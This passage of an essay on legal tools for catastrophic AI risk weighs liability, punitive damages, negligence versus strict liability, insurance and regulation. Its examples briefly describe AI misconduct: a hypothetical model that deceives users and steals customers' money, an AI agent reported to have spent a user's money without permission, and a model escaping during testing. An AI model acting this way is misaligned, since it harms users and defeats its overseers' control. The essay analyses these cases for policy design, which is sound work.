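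A much larger disaster would still exhaust Anthropic's $131 billion. The Covid-19 pandemic cost the world trillions of dollars. If a model helped someone cause $5 trillion of damage, the company could pay less than three cents on the dollar, even if victims received all of its money. Anthropic has also promised about $800 billion for computing power, so its suppliers might compete with victims in a bankruptcy. Lawsuits would also be impossible after a disaster that killed everyone.

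Insurance adds little. Semafor reported that estimates of OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks ranged up to $300 million, and that Anthropic would pay part of its $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds. According to Trout, existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers are also withdrawing from smaller AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

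A developer may also escape suit because nobody knows its model was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that if a criminal uses AI to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Rules would probably cost less to administer than lawsuits. An agency would have only a few frontier developers to inspect, whereas legal and other costs took up more than half of the money spent on asbestos suits.

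Liability therefore gives the largest developers a fairly strong reason to guard against a disaster costing a few billion dollars, if victims can trace the harm to them. If the disaster would cost trillions, the developers' superior knowledge is almost the only one of Shavell's considerations that still favors lawsuits.

### What can a court do before anyone is harmed?

A person who fears harm from a new AI model must show standing to sue in federal court. A future injury can be enough, but only if it is imminent. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists lacked standing to challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their calls. In 2021 it added that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction but not, by itself, a claim for damages.

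The nearest precedent is a 2008 lawsuit in which two men sued the US government to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The Ninth Circuit rejected the case in 2010, holding that a speculative fear is not an injury and that the US government did not control the collider.

The men's physics was bad, but a lawsuit over a better-founded fear might also fail if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Judges do accept small risks as grounds for a lawsuit when experts can measure them. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Each of the group's nearly half a million members faced about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule, so two or more of them would probably become ill. No expert can calculate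 the danger from a new AI model with similar confidence.

A plaintiff with standing also needs a legal claim, and negligence law generally doesn't provide one until someone suffers harm. State attorneys general have better prospects, because they can sue to stop a danger to the public without being injured themselves. But they would be asking judges to extend old public nuisance doctrines, such as those on blocked roads and polluted rivers, to software that nobody has yet misused.

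The test for an injunction is another obstacle. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar that environmental groups had won to protect whales. It held that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage has an expected cost of $10 billion, but a plaintiff trying to block it would fail this test, because a judge would ordinarily ask whether the harm is probable before weighing its size.

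An injunction also binds only the defendant, so a competitor could still release a similar model. The injunction's terms must be specific, too. The San Francisco judge could order OpenAI to lock one alleged stalker's account because the danger came from one man. If she ordered a developer to make its model safe against terrorists, she would have to decide which tests are good enough, with no staff to help her.

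### Punishing near misses

Before a disaster, lawsuits therefore work mainly through a company's fear of later damages, and that fear stops growing once the damages would bankrupt it. The best-known proposal for dealing with this comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to make a developer pay for the large risks it took even when the harm in a case is small.

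Suppose a model has a flaw that makes it deceive its users. The flaw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million. It also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller harm, such as the model stealing $10 million from customers. Under ordinary damages, the developer's expected cost from the theft is $1 million, and it could never pay for the catastrophe. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages after the theft, which a large developer could pay, the developer's expected cost would rise by $100 million, equal to the expected harm to others from the catastrophe.

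Weil would allow the extra damages for a small accident only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent it would also have reduced the larger danger. Stopping a model from deceiving people might well reduce that danger, while fixing a bad recipe would not. Real incidents can be harder to classify. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) notes that OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission, and suggests that the same failure could have allowed much larger losses. Whether the incident was also evidence of catastrophic risk is debatable.

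Weil accepts that the scheme has a serious limit, because it deters only large disasters that come with smaller, more likely accidents of the same kind. If a model helped nobody build a weapon until it helped someone kill a million people, there would be no earlier case to punish. In the comments on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also agreed that developers might learn to prevent the warning signs without doing much about the underlying danger. He therefore wants the award to depend heavily on how closely the warning signs and the danger are connected.

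The size of the award would be hard to defend because it depends on the chance of the catastrophe. Each side would hire its own experts to estimate that chance, and a jury would have to choose between them. With everything else in the example unchanged, a chance of one in a million implies an award of $100 million, and a chance of one in 1,000 implies $100 billion.

Constitutional law is another problem. The Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. But in 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Weil's proposal is probably not hopeless, but it would need new statutes in many states and then a favourable Supreme Court ruling.

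### Negligence or strict liability?

Weil also wants developers to pay for harm even when they have been careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already makes people who do those things pay for injuries regardless of fault, because the activities are dangerous even when done carefully.

Negligence is currently the only form of liability that clearly applies. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 guide by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, advises developers that failing to use the industry's best safety practices can greatly increase their exposure to liability. It also warns that states may differ sharply on whether a developer should pay when a criminal misuses its model.

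Ramakrishnan's 2026 article defends negligence as the main rule. Product liability covers only goods that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a model that escapes during internal testing or is stolen. Negligence covers both cases. In 2008, for instance, Florida's highest court held that a laboratory storing anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people.

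His strongest argument against strict liability concerns benefits. Suppose a developer freely releases a model that finds software flaws. Hospitals use it to repair their systems, and a few criminals use it to break into others. Under strict liability, the developer might pay for the break-ins but would get no credit for the attacks the model prevented, so it may not release the model. Weil would answer that developers and their customers capture most of AI's benefits while other people bear most of the risk, as he argues in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI. That answer is more convincing for a paid chatbot than for a free security tool.

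Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with behaviour that nobody knows how to prevent, because a jury could not name a precaution that the company should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court said the same in 2014 about drugs too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried to argue that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent, a defence that a jury would probably hear as an admission of fault.

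Strict liability also works badly when a disaster would bankrupt the company. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing between three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. The table adds the resulting costs for the developer and for society.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the developer under strict liability |
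|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, which is the worst of the three for society. Negligence does better if a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer can then spend $50 million and avoid liability. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but his own numbers do not support this. The comprehensive programme costs $190 million more than the basic one, and avoiding liability saves the developer only $50 million.

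The result depends on how much money the developer has. A developer with $131 billion would choose the comprehensive programme, the safest of the three, because under strict liability it would cost about $331 million, compared with $705 million for the advanced programme and $1.3 billion for the basic one. Strict liability therefore works better on the richest developers than Ramakrishnan's example suggests, at least for harms they could mostly pay for, but it would give a small competitor little reason to be careful.

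### Proof and silence

Weil doubts that many plaintiffs could prove that a developer's carelessness caused their harm. If a developer skipped a month of tests and its model later helped shut down a water system, the city would have to prove that the missing tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have acted.

Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax this requirement when a whole group of victims would otherwise lose, as they did for asbestos. In 1980 California's highest court let women sue the makers of a pregnancy drug that had harmed them before birth, although the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. Each manufacturer could be liable in proportion to its market share. Ramakrishnan would go further for AI and let a jury infer carelessness solely because a model did something that would be a serious crime for a person, such as stealing.

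His approach would help most when everyone knows which model did the damage. If nobody knows, dividing liability by market share is a poor solution, because models, unlike the pills, differ in what they can do and in how well their developers guard them.

Ramakrishnan is more worried about how liability affects safety research. A company that tests its model for dangerous abilities creates evidence that it knew about them, and plaintiffs can use this to seek punitive damages. A developer may also find it legally safer to publish a model's weights than to run the model on its own servers, because server logs could prove which model an attacker used, while a downloaded copy leaves no such record. *Catastrophic Liability (2025)* calls frontier developers' practices "often highly opaque", and the threat of lawsuits could make them more so.

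Legislators could reduce these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm they have caused or fail to hire independent auditors. Directors who hired no auditors could be personally liable after a catastrophe, even if their company went bankrupt. He also suggests penalties for a developer that lacked a safeguard a comparable competitor was using, if that safeguard might have prevented the disaster. He still thinks these measures would be inadequate, and that the law must require developers to investigate dangers and let independent experts check their work.

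### Compulsory insurance and safe harbours

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that stands to lose billions has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for bad practices. In a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised, Weil proposed insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. But Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance without liability probably would not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause, since a company that owes victims nothing has little to insure.

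Trout, who works for an insurer that specialises in AI, wants an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophes. He would encourage the few leading developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and would bar each from insuring itself through a subsidiary. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where American reactor operators jointly cover roughly $16 billion of damage from an accident. Trout expects insurers to counter the developers' overconfidence and their race for customers, but not to do much about their inability to pay for the worst disasters.

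Schwarcz and Wolff draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance. Insurers had little data because companies mostly kept attacks quiet. They relied on questionnaires, partly because customers disliked closer inspection and could switch insurers. They usually set premiums by revenue or industry. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Some insurers' lawyers discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been missing, in case a plaintiff obtained the report.

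Trout's mutual would solve part of this problem, because developers could not threaten to leave for a less intrusive insurer, but it would still have no history of catastrophes from which to set a price. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest rate would at least reflect investors' estimate of the risk.

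A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a standard. It was one of six tools that participants discussed in RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). SB 813, a California bill of 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified companies a defence in injury cases, but it did not pass that year. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding developers from some suits over errors by tools that professionals such as doctors use, if the developers publish how their models work.

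Safe harbours would answer the companies' complaint that they cannot tell what juries will demand, and they might encourage testing. The 1998 copyright law for websites has worked similarly. But copyright owners can see what a website has removed, while nobody knows which tests would prevent an AI catastrophe. If a developer earns protection by passing today's tests, it has less reason to look for dangers the tests miss. Ramakrishnan's penalty for neglecting a competitor's safeguard avoids this problem, because the standard rises whenever one developer improves its safeguards.

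### What lawsuits do better than regulators

The best practical argument for lawsuits is that nobody has to pass a law first. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that tort liability applies unless a statute removes it. A new president could cancel Biden's reporting order in a day but has no power to cancel a victim's negligence claim under state law.

Legislators have mostly added to these claims. A 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would let injured people sue developers under rules similar to product liability. Most recent bills, including proposals in Michigan and Florida, respond to harm from chatbots. The European Commission, by contrast, withdrew its planned AI liability directive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

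Lawsuits can also expose internal documents, as they did with asbestos. Several complaints over ChatGPT allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week before it released GPT-4o. In discovery, the plaintiffs can demand the records that would confirm or refute this. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the bad publicity from a lawsuit often deters companies more than the money they lose. Strict liability might make lawsuits slightly less likely to expose such records, because plaintiffs who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to look for it.

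Courts are also harder for an industry to win over than an agency is. A new AI regulator would have to recruit from the same small group of experts that the developers employ, and many of its staff might hope to return to the companies. Hundreds of judges and randomly chosen jurors have no such career at stake. Developers can still protect themselves by settling in secret or lobbying legislators for immunity, and they can usually afford better expert witnesses than a bereaved family can.

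Weil thinks these advantages are enough to make liability the centre of AI governance, while the Lawfare article gave it a supporting role until regulators take over. Weil concedes that liability gives developers little incentive to fund safety research that would benefit every company, since whoever funds it bears the whole cost. Chen and colleagues find a similar gap in an economic model, where liability can control ordinary risks quite well but rules can do better when a company must choose whether to fund research aimed specifically at extreme risks.

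### Why use both?

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally best. Regulators make mistakes because they know too little about each company, and companies take too little care because they may escape suit or be unable to pay. Because these faults are different, each method can make up for some of the other's.

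Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, added a reason to combine lawsuits with safety rules that applies even to a company with plenty of money. Companies can take too little care because they do not know exactly what a court will consider reasonable. A safety rule can correct that, and it can be less strict than it would need to be without lawsuits.

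Suppose again that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Spending $2 million on testing halves that chance, $4 million cuts it to a quarter, and $5 million removes it. The developer thinks that if it spends less than $5 million and disaster follows, it has an even chance of losing in court. It will spend $2 million, because its expected total cost, including damages, is then $4.5 million, which is less than the cost of full testing. If a regulator requires at least $4 million of testing and the developer spends only that, its expected total cost is $5.25 million, so it prefers to spend the full $5 million. The regulator did not need to know the ideal amount, because the threat of a lawsuit led the developer to spend the last $1 million.

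Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, closed a gap in the argument for combining liability with safety regulation by adding one mild assumption. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found another reason to combine them. Money cannot fully compensate people for death or serious injury, so negligence law alone gives the wrong incentives in the cases that matter most here.

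California already has a weak version of this combination. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, but a developer whose negligence caused $1 billion of damage could be liable for the full amount. The reports SB 53 requires would help plaintiffs show what the company knew, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect those reports to give insurers and regulators the data that cyber insurers lacked.

A company that meets a safety rule can usually still be held liable for negligence, so regulation and lawsuits can operate side by side unless Congress decides otherwise. The wording of any federal law that overrides state AI rules will therefore greatly affect which lawsuits remain possible. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked many injury suits by patients, although the clause did not mention lawsuits.
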